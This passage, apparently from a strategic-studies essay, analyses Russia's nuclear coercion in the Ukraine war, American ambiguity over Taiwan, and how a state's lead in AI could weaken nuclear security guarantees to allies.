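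Other delays in sending weapons had several causes. American officials said that Abrams tanks needed too much fuel and maintenance, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz did not want Germany to send tanks unless the United States did. Pilots needed months of training, and the Pentagon worried about running short of missiles. When President Trump declined to send Tomahawk cruise missiles in October 2025, he mentioned both American stocks and the danger of escalation.

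Delays in arms deliveries gave Russia time to prepare. It built deep minefields in the south before Ukraine's 2023 offensive, which failed, and moved aircraft away from bases near the border before Ukraine could hit them with ATACMS. Earlier deliveries would have helped Ukraine, though nobody can show that they would have changed the course of the war.

Gradual deliveries may also have made escalation less likely. Like the child in Schelling's example who wades into the water little by little, Western governments added weapons in steps that were each too small to justify a nuclear response. Critics of the delays point out that Russia never retaliated with nuclear weapons, but that doesn't show how it would have reacted if the West had sent everything in March 2022.

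### Ukraine's refusal to yield

Russia's nuclear threats almost entirely failed to make Ukraine give up territory. On September 21, 2022, Putin called up 300,000 reservists, promised to use all available means to defend Russia's territory and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Ukraine kept attacking in all four, and on November 11 its troops entered Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion began.

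In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers. These attacks fit the wider record of nuclear threats against non-nuclear states, which rarely bring concessions when the target is fighting for its survival. Many Ukrainians also had reason to fear life under Russian occupation, so surrender did not look safe.

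Pressure from Ukraine's main supplier worked much faster. In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. About a week later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. Ukraine was already open to some kind of truce, and the proposal did not require it to give up land. But the episode shows how much influence a state can have by withholding satellite images and targeting data that another country's army depends on.

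### The alarm of autumn 2022

American officials came closest to expecting Russia to use nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022, as its army retreated. David Sanger of the *New York Times* later reported a CIA warning that the chance could rise to 50 percent or more if Ukrainian forces broke through in the south and threatened Crimea. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) gives the same figure for a Ukrainian encirclement of the Russian troops near Kherson.

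These were estimates of what Russia would do if its army suffered a disaster. If the chance of such a disaster was 20 percent, a 50 percent chance of nuclear use in response would mean an overall risk of 10 percent, which is still very high. American officials also had intelligence that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon. Putin was apparently not part of those conversations, and the officials saw no sign that Russia was moving warheads into position.

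Washington warned Moscow publicly and privately. Sullivan said in September that any nuclear use would bring "catastrophic consequences." Woodward reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, in October that if Russia used nuclear weapons, the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its actions in Ukraine. CIA director William Burns repeated the warning to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara in November. The administration did not publicly commit to a particular response. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also spoke out in November against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

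Russia may have held back because of these warnings, or because it feared losing Chinese support. The disaster the CIA feared also never happened, because Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnipro River in fairly good order. A nuclear weapon would have been of limited use against Ukraine's dispersed army, and it would have contaminated land Putin had just claimed as Russian. Putin said in late October that using one made no political or military sense. Burns later said the risk had been genuine. But Putin's intentions remain unknown, so the episode can't show which restraint mattered most.

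### The 2024 doctrine

On November 19, 2024, Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state participates in or supports it. It also allows a nuclear response if Russia has reliable information that a large number of aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched toward it and are crossing its border.

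Ukraine tested the doctrine the day Putin approved it by firing American ATACMS missiles at an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region, while Ukrainian troops were occupying part of Kursk. Russia responded two days later by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but had none, and Moscow told Washington about the launch shortly beforehand. In March 2025 Ukraine sent more than 300 drones into Russia in one night, and again Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

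Russia could say that none of this contradicted its doctrine, which permits nuclear use without requiring it and does not define a critical threat. The response shows that meeting the published conditions does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but it is weak evidence of what Russia would do if it were about to lose Crimea or its army were collapsing.

### Did the threats succeed?

Keir Giles argues in *Russian Nuclear Intimidation* (2023), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that Russia's nuclear threats succeeded because they persuaded Western governments to limit their support for Ukraine. Anna Clara Arndt, Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco argue in *Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine* (2023) that the threats failed.

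Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. The threats look successful if the measure is whether NATO stayed out of the fighting, but unsuccessful if it is whether Ukraine surrendered or Western aid stopped. Both judgments can be right, since a threat may deter one country from joining a war without compelling another to stop fighting.

The two sides disagree about how much Russia's nuclear arsenal slowed Western aid. If Western governments would have sent Ukraine tanks and missiles in mid-2022 against a non-nuclear Russia, the arsenal delayed those weapons by a year or more. Its effect was much smaller if training, stocks and alliance politics would have delayed them anyway. The evidence supports a position between these two for long-range missiles, where officials openly discussed escalation, and is weaker for tanks and aircraft.

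A separate question is whether Russia's nuclear warnings influenced Western leaders or only its arsenal did. Leaders responded less to the warnings as one after another passed without nuclear use, but even Ukraine's boldest supporters in NATO did not send combat units.

### The war and the talks in late 2026

The war was still going on in early December 2026. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11 for their first peace talks in nine months. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but not on territory (Rouhana, *Russia and Ukraine say some progress made at talks*, 2026). Putin wanted the whole eastern region of Donbas in return for peace, and Ukraine refused to surrender it. Ukrainian officials said unofficially that Russia had declined to discuss a ceasefire, territory or energy (Meduza, *Three days of Ukraine peace talks and diplomatic meetings*, 2026).

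American envoys then flew to Moscow, and the two sides agreed in principle to another round that could include Europeans. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that by December 4 the two sides had set no date, and that Russian missiles and drones had hit Kyiv every day for a week. Britain and France accused Russia that day of "blatant stalling tactics."

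On January 6, 2026, the leaders of the Coalition of the Willing, a mostly European group, met in Paris with Ukraine and American envoys. They agreed on "politically and legally binding guarantees" for Ukraine's security after the war and on a multinational force with French and British troops, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends* (2026). In July the coalition said the force was ready to operate and the guarantees would take effect once a ceasefire did (Bundesregierung (2026)).

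The American role is less clear. Reuters (2026) reported that in Paris the United States had backed the coalition's guarantees for the first time. But European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) reported that the United States was not formally a party to the declaration, and that the final text omitted an American commitment to support the force if Russia attacked again.

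On November 19, Trump's envoy and son-in-law Jared Kushner said in Berlin that Trump was ready to offer guarantees modeled on Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause, and to seek Congress's approval for them. The guarantees would have to be part of a wider settlement, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). Kushner also said that any guarantee must be unlikely ever to be used, and Kyiv said it had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky asked what the United States and Europe would do if Russia attacked again (Euronews, *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee*, 2026).

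Some European governments were hopeful about the offer but feared that Ukraine would have to make concessions to Russia to get it (NV's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026)). Analysts quoted by the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) warned of another Budapest Memorandum.

### What would make a new guarantee more credible

A new agreement would improve on the 1994 text simply by committing its signatories to act if Russia attacked. It could list the first steps, such as deliveries of air-defense missiles within days and sanctions that return automatically. Russia would readily believe such a promise, because Western governments have armed Ukraine and sanctioned Russia since 2022. But Russia has kept fighting despite those measures, so the promise might not deter it.

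A promise to fight would frighten Russia more but would be harder to believe, because the same governments have refused for years to fight Russia over Ukraine. They had not promised to fight, and breaking a new promise would damage their standing with other allies, so they would have somewhat more reason to act than they did in 2022. But the danger of nuclear war would be the same.

The promise may also need more credibility than the 5 percent in Healey's rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that as many as 325,000 Russian soldiers had died in the war, so the Russian government evidently puts a high value on controlling Ukraine. In the earlier formula, if the attacker's possible gain rises from 10 points to 60 while its possible loss stays at 190, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 60 ÷ (60 + 190), or 24 percent.

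Approval by Congress would make the guarantee more credible, because a future president would find it harder to dismiss as a predecessor's personal promise. A treaty would also show broad political backing, because it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. But like NATO's treaty, it could not make a president send troops.

Foreign soldiers in Ukraine would probably add more, especially if they could slow a Russian advance. They would come from two nuclear powers, although Ukraine is not among the countries in Macron's nuclear initiative. A few battalions far from the front would be easier for Russia to bypass, and their governments could withdraw them in a crisis. Russia opposes foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026). Because the coalition's guarantees begin only with a ceasefire, Russia can block them by continuing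 the war.

Ukraine's own army may be the most dependable part of any security arrangement. The Coalition of the Willing's *Paris Declaration* (2026) calls Ukraine's ability to defend itself critically important to its future. A strong Ukrainian army could prevent a quick Russian victory, which would give foreign governments time to decide whether to help and make any help they sent more useful.

### What Russia lacked and an AI leader might have

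Russia's nuclear arsenal kept allied troops out of the war, but Russia still had to defeat the Ukrainian army, and it could not. It failed to destroy Ukraine's air defenses in the first days, and its columns stalled outside Kyiv. Four years later it was still bargaining for the part of Donbas it had not captured. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear powers to keep their nuclear weapons out of proxy wars in general, so that the side with the stronger conventional forces usually wins. They argue that a state leading in AGI could therefore start such wars with impunity.

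A nuclear-armed state that leads in AI might combine Russia's ability to keep other armies away with the conventional strength Russia lacked. It would not need new nuclear threats, because its arsenal would already discourage intervention. It could use better sensors and cheap drones to find the kinds of air defenses and supply convoys that Russia missed.

A faster attack would also limit the help that reached the victim. Ukraine survived the first weeks mostly with its own army, American intelligence and portable missiles, and received most of its heavier Western weapons later. If Russia had taken Kyiv in a week, Western governments would never have had to decide whether to send tanks or F-16s. A country facing an AI leader might have to stockpile the equivalent weapons before the war. If those weapons depended on foreign AI models or satellites, the supplier could cut off access, as Washington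 did to Ukraine in March 2025.

Better technology would not have corrected all of Russia's mistakes. Putin expected many Ukrainians to accept a new government, and Russia sent too few soldiers to control a country of about 40 million people once they resisted. A state with an AI lead could misjudge another country in the same way, although with a stronger army than Russia's it might capture the capital before discovering its mistake.

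## Taiwan under American strategic ambiguity

Taiwan, like Ukraine, has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges another country to fight for it. China, which has nuclear weapons, claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Unlike Ukraine, Taiwan is an island, about 130 kilometers from the Chinese coast. An invader would have to cross the sea, and so would any weapons and fuel that other countries sent.

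### What American law requires

The United States had a defense treaty with Taiwan until the end of 1979, when it lapsed because Washington had recognized the communist government in Beijing. Congress partly replaced it with the Taiwan Relations Act, *Public Law 96-8* (1979), which makes it American policy to provide Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist "any resort to force or other forms of coercion" against it. The United States must supply enough weapons for "a sufficient self-defense capability," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*.

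The Taiwan Relations Act leaves the president and Congress to decide what arms Taiwan needs to defend itself and how the United States should respond to an attack. A president could maintain forces able to defend Taiwan and still lawfully decide not to use them.

Washington also stopped Taiwan from building its own nuclear deterrent. Taiwan began secret nuclear work after China's first test in 1964, and American pressure restricted it in the 1970s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who was informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. A new program would take years and might provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

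### Deterring both Beijing and Taipei

Strategic ambiguity is the United States' practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. The American Conservative notes that the policy is meant to deter both China from invading and Taiwan from declaring independence. China has to consider that the United States might fight, while Taiwan can't be sure that it would. Deterring a declaration of independence protects the United States against entrapment, because China would probably treat one as grounds for war.

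Suppose Beijing would attack if it thought the chance of American intervention was below 30 percent, and Taipei would declare independence only if it thought the chance was above 80 percent. If both put the chance between those figures, neither acts. But as China's forces improve, Beijing expects to lose less in a war, so deterring it takes a higher chance of intervention. If the required chance rises to 85 percent, no estimate they share would deter both. Washington could still deter both by promising to fight only if Taiwan had not provoked the attack, but both governments would have to agree on what counts as provocation.

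### The arguments for clarity and ambiguity

Matthew Turpin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council during Trump's first term, argues for a clearer promise in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. His argument has three main premises:

1. Ambiguity suited the early 1980s, when China could not invade Taiwan and wanted American help against the Soviet Union. Neither is true now.
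2. Chinese leaders would attack only if they thought the United States was unwilling or unable to stop them.
3. Ambiguity makes the United States look unwilling, and it lets presidents avoid explaining to voters why Taiwan might be worth a war.

Turpin would keep the "One China" policy, under which Washington recognizes Beijing as China's government and acknowledges its claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. He thinks the promise could remain conditional, so Taipei would not control the American decision.

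The first premise is hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because Chinese military planners have long prepared for American intervention and a speech might not change their estimate much. Press's research suggests they would pay more attention to American forces and interests than to a speech. Preparing the American public is a better reason for clarity, since fewer than half of Americans supported using troops to defend Taiwan in the Chicago Council's 2025 poll.

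Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, argued against a guarantee in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Her main concern was that a promise the American military was not ready to keep could provoke China to attack. Defenders of ambiguity add that Beijing can tolerate the present arrangement as long as it believes unification is still possible, and that an unconditional promise might encourage Taiwan to take risks.

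The fear that Taiwan would act recklessly now looks overstated. Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), describes Taiwanese voters' "clear and stable preference" for the status quo. It is harder to judge whether an explicit American commitment would provoke Beijing. Biden said four times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and China did not attack. But his officials insisted each time that policy had not changed, and a formal guarantee would be a bigger step than his statements were.

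Other critics object to ambiguity because it keeps war with China possible. Swaine (2025), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint, calls it "dangerous and misaligned with U.S. interests." In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, Jennifer Kavanagh cites the admission in the 2025 US National Security Strategy that the American military cannot deter China in the region without allied help. Swaine thinks China would still be unlikely to invade under his approach because the risks would remain high, but possible American intervention is one of the largest of those risks.

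### American policy in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). The next month Congress informally approved another package, worth about $14 billion, which still needed Trump's approval. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said he was holding it "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip," the Associated Press reported in *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Xi had told him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts," according to the Chinese account in Madhani and Price (2026), *Trump keeps the door open to a call with Taiwan's president*.

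Using the sale as a bargaining chip conflicts with the spirit of the Six Assurances, which President Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982. One assurance was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. In June, American diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that the assurances still stood but gave no date for the sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*).

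Before Xi visited the White House on September 24, Beijing was believed to have threatened to cancel the summit if Trump approved the Taiwan arms package. At the meeting, Xi urged Trump to keep to "the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence," according to Glaser and Noah Munk's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (German Marshall Fund). The United States usually says it does not support independence, which stops short of opposing it. Trump did not adopt Xi's wording. Chew (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* that the two did not discuss the island in detail.

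Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and that Trump said he did not support Taiwan independence, the traditional American wording. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported that the arms package was still awaiting Trump's approval that day.

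The administration says it is holding up arms sales to Taiwan because it needs munitions for the Iran war. Glaser and Munk count three earlier disruptions in arms sales since 2005, so a delay does not prove that Washington is abandoning Taiwan. DeLisle expects more continuity than Trump's remarks suggest, partly because Congress and many officials support Taiwan. But Glaser and Munk argue that China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in when Taiwan gets weapons. Although uncertainty about whether America would fight may help to deter both sides, doubts about missile deliveries only make Taiwan easier to attack.

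### China's nuclear buildup

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads was in the low 200s. Its December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's independent estimate was about 600 in January 2025. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, but China has also built hundreds of missile silos and improved its submarines and mobile missiles, so more of its weapons would probably survive an American attack.

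This makes intervention riskier. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Return to Strategic Ambiguity* (2025) asks whether a president would trade an American city for Taipei. Under the condition given earlier for when a protector will fight, Washington will accept less risk of a nuclear war the more damage that war would do.

But a secure arsenal could also lower the risk of nuclear war, because China has less reason to launch its missiles early if it is confident that enough of them would survive. Suppose Washington values Taiwan's freedom at 20 points, and China's buildup raises the damage from a nuclear war from 400 points to 1,000. The highest risk Washington will accept falls from 5 percent (20/400) to 2 percent (20/1,000). If the actual risk falls from 6 percent to 1.5 percent, it drops below the limit, and the United States becomes more willing to intervene despite the greater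 damage.

Another reply is that the American defense of Taiwan is mainly conventional. Washington would try to sink an invasion fleet, and would not have to threaten a nuclear first strike to do it. American commanders did plan for nuclear strikes on China during the 1958 crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands, and the United States kept nuclear weapons on Taiwan until 1974, but the reply is sound for the period since then. Taiwan now has no American nuclear promise for China's buildup to cancel, though the buildup does make a president think harder about a conventional war that could turn nuclear.

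### What the wargames found

The best-known public wargames are by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, published by CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports 24 runs of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. Success required Taiwan to keep fighting and the United States to intervene quickly, operate from bases in Japan and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. China won when the designers kept the United States out of the war.

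The 2023 project did not model nuclear use, but its designers allowed it in another 15 runs of an invasion set in 2028, described in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024). Chinese teams felt the strongest pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing, so a successful conventional defense could create the greatest nuclear danger. Some runs ended in a general nuclear exchange. Offering China a way to back down without humiliation helped more than nuclear threats did.

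*Lights Out?* (2025) tested a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 26 war games. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and without resupply its natural gas ran out in about ten days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in about 20 weeks. Convoys could bring in supplies, sometimes with heavy losses. A blockade gives the United States more time to decide than an invasion does, but it must still decide whether to risk firing on Chinese ships.

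These results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions, and all three projects came from much the same team. One assumption that mattered a great deal in the invasion games was whether an American missile built for land targets could also hit moving ships. The projects mostly used weapons already in service or expected by the date of the scenario, and none gave either side a large AI lead. The games are also little help in predicting whether a president would intervene, because the designers usually decided that in advance.

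### Chips as protection and as a target

Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, including most of those used to train AI models. Turpin considers this industry critical to the American economy and to the US military's technological advantage. The industry may also protect Taiwan, since China buys Taiwanese chips too and the United States has more reason to fight for the island. This idea is often called the "silicon shield."

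The same chips could make China more willing to attack. American export controls already restrict China's access to the best chips, so a war that stopped production could hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Capturing the factories would not be enough to run them, since they depend on local engineers, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, but China would not have to run them to gain this advantage. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind in AI might value slowing American progress, though that would be a poor reason by itself to risk nuclear war.

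Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, now also produces advanced chips in Arizona. As production there grows, China will gain less by stopping Taiwanese output, but the United States will have less reason to defend the island.

### How an AI lead could change the fight

A Chinese AI lead could help an invasion by countering the defenses that worked in the wargames. Better sensors might locate Taiwan's mobile missile launchers or American submarines, and better software might help Chinese ships shoot down incoming missiles. A quicker victory would leave Washington less time to decide whether to intervene. But Chinese troops would still have to cross the strait and bring supplies after them. Turpin notes that an invasion force has to gather at a particular time and place, which gives defenders a chance to detect it. If the invasion succeeded, China would have to govern 23 million people.

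The AI lead would add less to a blockade. Drones could reduce the number of sailors needed to track and stop merchant ships, and cyberattacks could disrupt ports. But much of a blockade's pressure comes from Taiwan's small fuel reserves, which Taiwan could enlarge without better AI.

A Chinese lead in AI might first help with coercion short of war. China could combine cyberattacks on banks and the power grid with propaganda tailored to particular voters, and deny involvement. But to gain political control, Beijing would have to persuade Taiwan's government that accepting its terms was safe. That assurance would be hard to believe because Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020 after promising the city autonomy.

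An American lead in AI would help Taiwan most against an invasion. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" of drones that would delay China for a month while other forces arrived. AI could let one operator direct many more of these drones and help them find ships when China jams their communications. The lead would help less against a blockade, because merchant crews and insurers would still have to accept the danger of sailing. It could help Taiwan defend against cyberattacks by repairing its software faster, if Washington shared its best models.

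An American lead in AI could also make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI could make states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do, even if they are wrong. If Chinese leaders believed that American drones would make an invasion impossible by 2030, they might attack in 2028.

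## Nuclear guarantees from a protector that has fallen behind in AI

A United States that had fallen behind China in AI would still have submarines able to destroy Chinese cities. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if such forces stay secure, losing the AI race means "losing the power to police the globe" but not the ability to defend American territory. They expect proxy wars to become much more common, but think the risk of all-out nuclear war might hardly rise, provided the country leading in AI did not invade countries whose nuclear arsenals still worked.

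For treaty allies such as Japan and Poland, this suggests that the American guarantee would weaken gradually. It would probably hold longest against the invasion of an ally whose loss would badly hurt the United States, and fail first over small territories and quick seizures. Much would depend on whether the AI leader could protect its own cities and how long the ally could hold out.

### Why extended deterrence would fail before direct deterrence

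Unlike a government facing conquest, a protector can still save its own cities by staying out of the war. Defense Priorities argues that extended deterrence becomes less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to the protector.

Under the earlier condition for when a protector will fight, an AI lead could weaken deterrence of attacks on an ally without weakening deterrence of attacks on the protector itself. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war and values its independence at 900 points and an ally's at 20. It will accept up to a 90 percent risk of nuclear war to save itself, but only 2 percent to save the ally. If the AI leader's new weapons raise the risk that resisting leads to nuclear war from 1.5 percent to 5 percent, the country will still defend itself but will no longer defend the ally.

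### How a lag would weaken the promise

The United States would try to defend an ally mainly with aircraft, ships and conventional missiles. If the state leading in AI could destroy most of these in the first days of a war, the US president would have to threaten nuclear use much earlier or accept defeat. Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that Chinese missiles already endanger American forces in the western Pacific, and that better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

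In Europe, the guarantee may come to depend more on nuclear weapons even without an AI lead, because Washington now expects its allies to handle conventional deterrence, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) notes. Russia is unlikely to lead in AI, but the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says China could supply it with computing power and advanced models.

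A fast attack would cause a different problem. If the leader seized an ally's territory in three days and the protector needed a week to consult its allies and move its forces, it would be too late to deter the invasion, and the protector would have to compel the leader to leave. A very short war would also carry less risk of accidental escalation, as in Schram's model, so the protector would have less risk to threaten the leader with.

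The leader might also reduce the harm that retaliation could do to it. The cheap interceptors and submarine-tracking satellites that Pimpale describes would not have to work perfectly to do this. Pimpale adds that very accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could destroy missile silos while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make a government more willing to consider a first strike.

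Limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation looks harder against the United States than against Britain or France. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a state leading in AI that found every American submarine but one would still be in great danger. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has only one on patrol. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop a single North Korean long-range missile, but small arsenals are still easier to defend against than large ones. The European guarantees that might replace an American one could therefore lose credibility first.

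Finally, a protector that was unsure how many of its weapons would survive might save them all for its own defense. A submarine that fires a few missiles gives away its position. Suppose a government thinks that to be safe from attack, it needs 20 warheads that can reach the leader's cities. If it expects 200 to survive, it can use ten for an ally and still have enough, but if it expects only 25, it can't. No past crisis has tested this reasoning.

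A protector that feared for its arsenal might not become passive. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that AI tracking of nuclear forces could push states to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons. The state leading in AI would have to take that danger into account.

### Reworking the calculation

These numbers are again invented and only illustrate how the effects combine. The attacker gains 10 points if the protector stands aside. The table shows how much more credible the protector's guarantee must be to deter the attacker as an AI lead reduces the attacker's expected loss from a war with the protector.

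| Attacker's expected loss if the protector fights | Credibility needed to deter an attack |
|---|---|
| 190 points | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
| 40 points | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| 10 points | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |

The lead also changes the protector's decision. If defending the ally now carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war and the protector tolerates only 2 percent, it does not fight. The attacker cannot be certain of this, because a protector that valued the ally at more than 50 points would still fight. If the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the protector values the ally that highly, the guarantee's credibility is 10 percent.

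That is enough to deter an attacker who expects to lose 190 points, but not one who expects to lose 40. A guarantee could therefore survive a drop in either its credibility or the attacker's expected losses, but fail if both fell.

However, the two changes partly offset each other, because a 5 percent risk of nuclear war also threatens the attacker. If the attacker would also lose 1,000 points in such a war, its expected loss is at least 50 points, and the required credibility cannot rise above 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 percent. To reduce its expected loss to 10 points, the attacker would have to limit its own damage in a nuclear war to 200 points or less. It would need missile defenses or a partly successful first strike that prevented at least 80 percent of the damage, which better conventional weapons cannot do. Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that any government could count on either.

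Allies would probably lose confidence before deterrence failed, because, as Healey observed, they need more convincing than an attacker does.

### Reasons the guarantee might hold

Even a small nuclear risk may deter a leader that is growing rich from AI. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers what the United States would do if it gained a decisive advantage from artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. It notes that confronting China could divert resources from very fast economic growth and sacrifice gains from trade. If conquest were worth only 2 points to the leader instead of 10, and it expected to lose 40 in a war with the protector, the credibility needed to deter it would fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent. The required credibility would not fall much if the leader wanted the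 territory for nationalist reasons.

Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders. That would help an ally only if the ally could get tools close to the leader's, and a protector that has fallen behind may not have such tools to share.

The lead might be too short to matter. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary advantages can appear. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never used this advantage to launch a first strike. American models have recently led Chinese models by an average of seven months, and a lead of that length could disappear before the leader built the weapons it made possible.

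But an AI lead could grow in a way that a lead in submarine tracking did not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about building security guarantees into AI hardware, points out that an early lead could speed up development of the next AI systems. Other states might then find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continued.

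Governments might also fail to recognize a lead. Delaney thinks rapid AI progress would probably take months or years, long enough for a rival to detect it, but that even good spies may not be able to tell what an unprecedented technology will do. If the leader did not understand its own advantage, the guarantee would still deter it. The ally would be worse off if only the leader understood the advantage, because the guarantee would look sound until the invasion began.

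The best historical objection is that NATO expected for decades to lose a long conventional war, and no attack came. But NATO's weakness was partly a choice, because its members were richer than the Soviet bloc and decided not to pay for the army they had planned. A protector behind in AI might be unable to fix its weakness by spending more. The Soviet Union also could not expect to escape terrible damage in a nuclear war, and its invasion would have required large troop movements that NATO had some chance of seeing in advance. Cyberattacks and drones could give much less warning. The precedent is therefore most reassuring for an ally as important as West Germany was, facing a leader whose cities are still exposed to nuclear attack, and offers little reassurance to an ally worried about losing an island.

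### Troops, shared control and stronger defenses

President Eisenhower proposed moving nuclear weapons to Europe in the mid-1950s (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). A protector that had fallen behind in AI could try this again. But the evidence on tripwires and stationed weapons suggests that forces abroad deter mainly by being able to fight, and an AI leader might destroy them at their bases in the first hour of a war. That threat would put officers under the same pressure to use nuclear weapons early as in the Cold War. Small, scattered units with their own missiles would be more useful.

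Letting the ally launch the weapons would address the credibility problem more directly. A Polish government facing conquest would accept far more risk than an American president would for Poland. But Poland would then be a nuclear-armed state deterring attacks on itself, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids handing over control of the weapons. Poland could start a nuclear war that drew in the United States, and an attacker would have a reason to strike before the handover was complete. Washington kept a veto over the Multilateral Force in the 1960s, and giving up that control would be no safer if the United States had fallen behind in AI.

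Strong conventional defenses could help deter an attack even if the protector's guarantee became no more credible. Suppose they make an attack less likely to succeed, which reduces its value to the attacker from 10 points to 4. If the attacker expects to lose 40 points should the protector fight, the credibility needed to deter the attack falls from 20 percent to 4 ÷ 44, or about 9 percent. The guarantee with 10 percent credibility, which failed before, would now be just enough.

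Fearon recommends protecting conventional missiles the way nuclear powers protect their arsenals, by putting them on submarines, trucks and bombers that an enemy cannot find all at once. He thinks existing technology could make American and allied missiles much more secure. This looks like the most promising remedy, because the ally would only have to slow the attacker enough for others to act. The ally would still need time to build these defenses, and a state that leads in AI and has much cheaper weapons might wear them down.

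The protector could instead try to close the gap. Pimpale suggests that a lagging nuclear power could build more missiles and submarines, sabotage the leader's AI projects or negotiate limits. More weapons would keep the leader's possible losses high, though the leader might be able to counter each one for less than it cost to build. The leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that helped only its rival.

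Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are personal guesses about a state that fears for itself. A protector would be less likely to take such risks to keep a promise to an ally.

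### Automated retaliation

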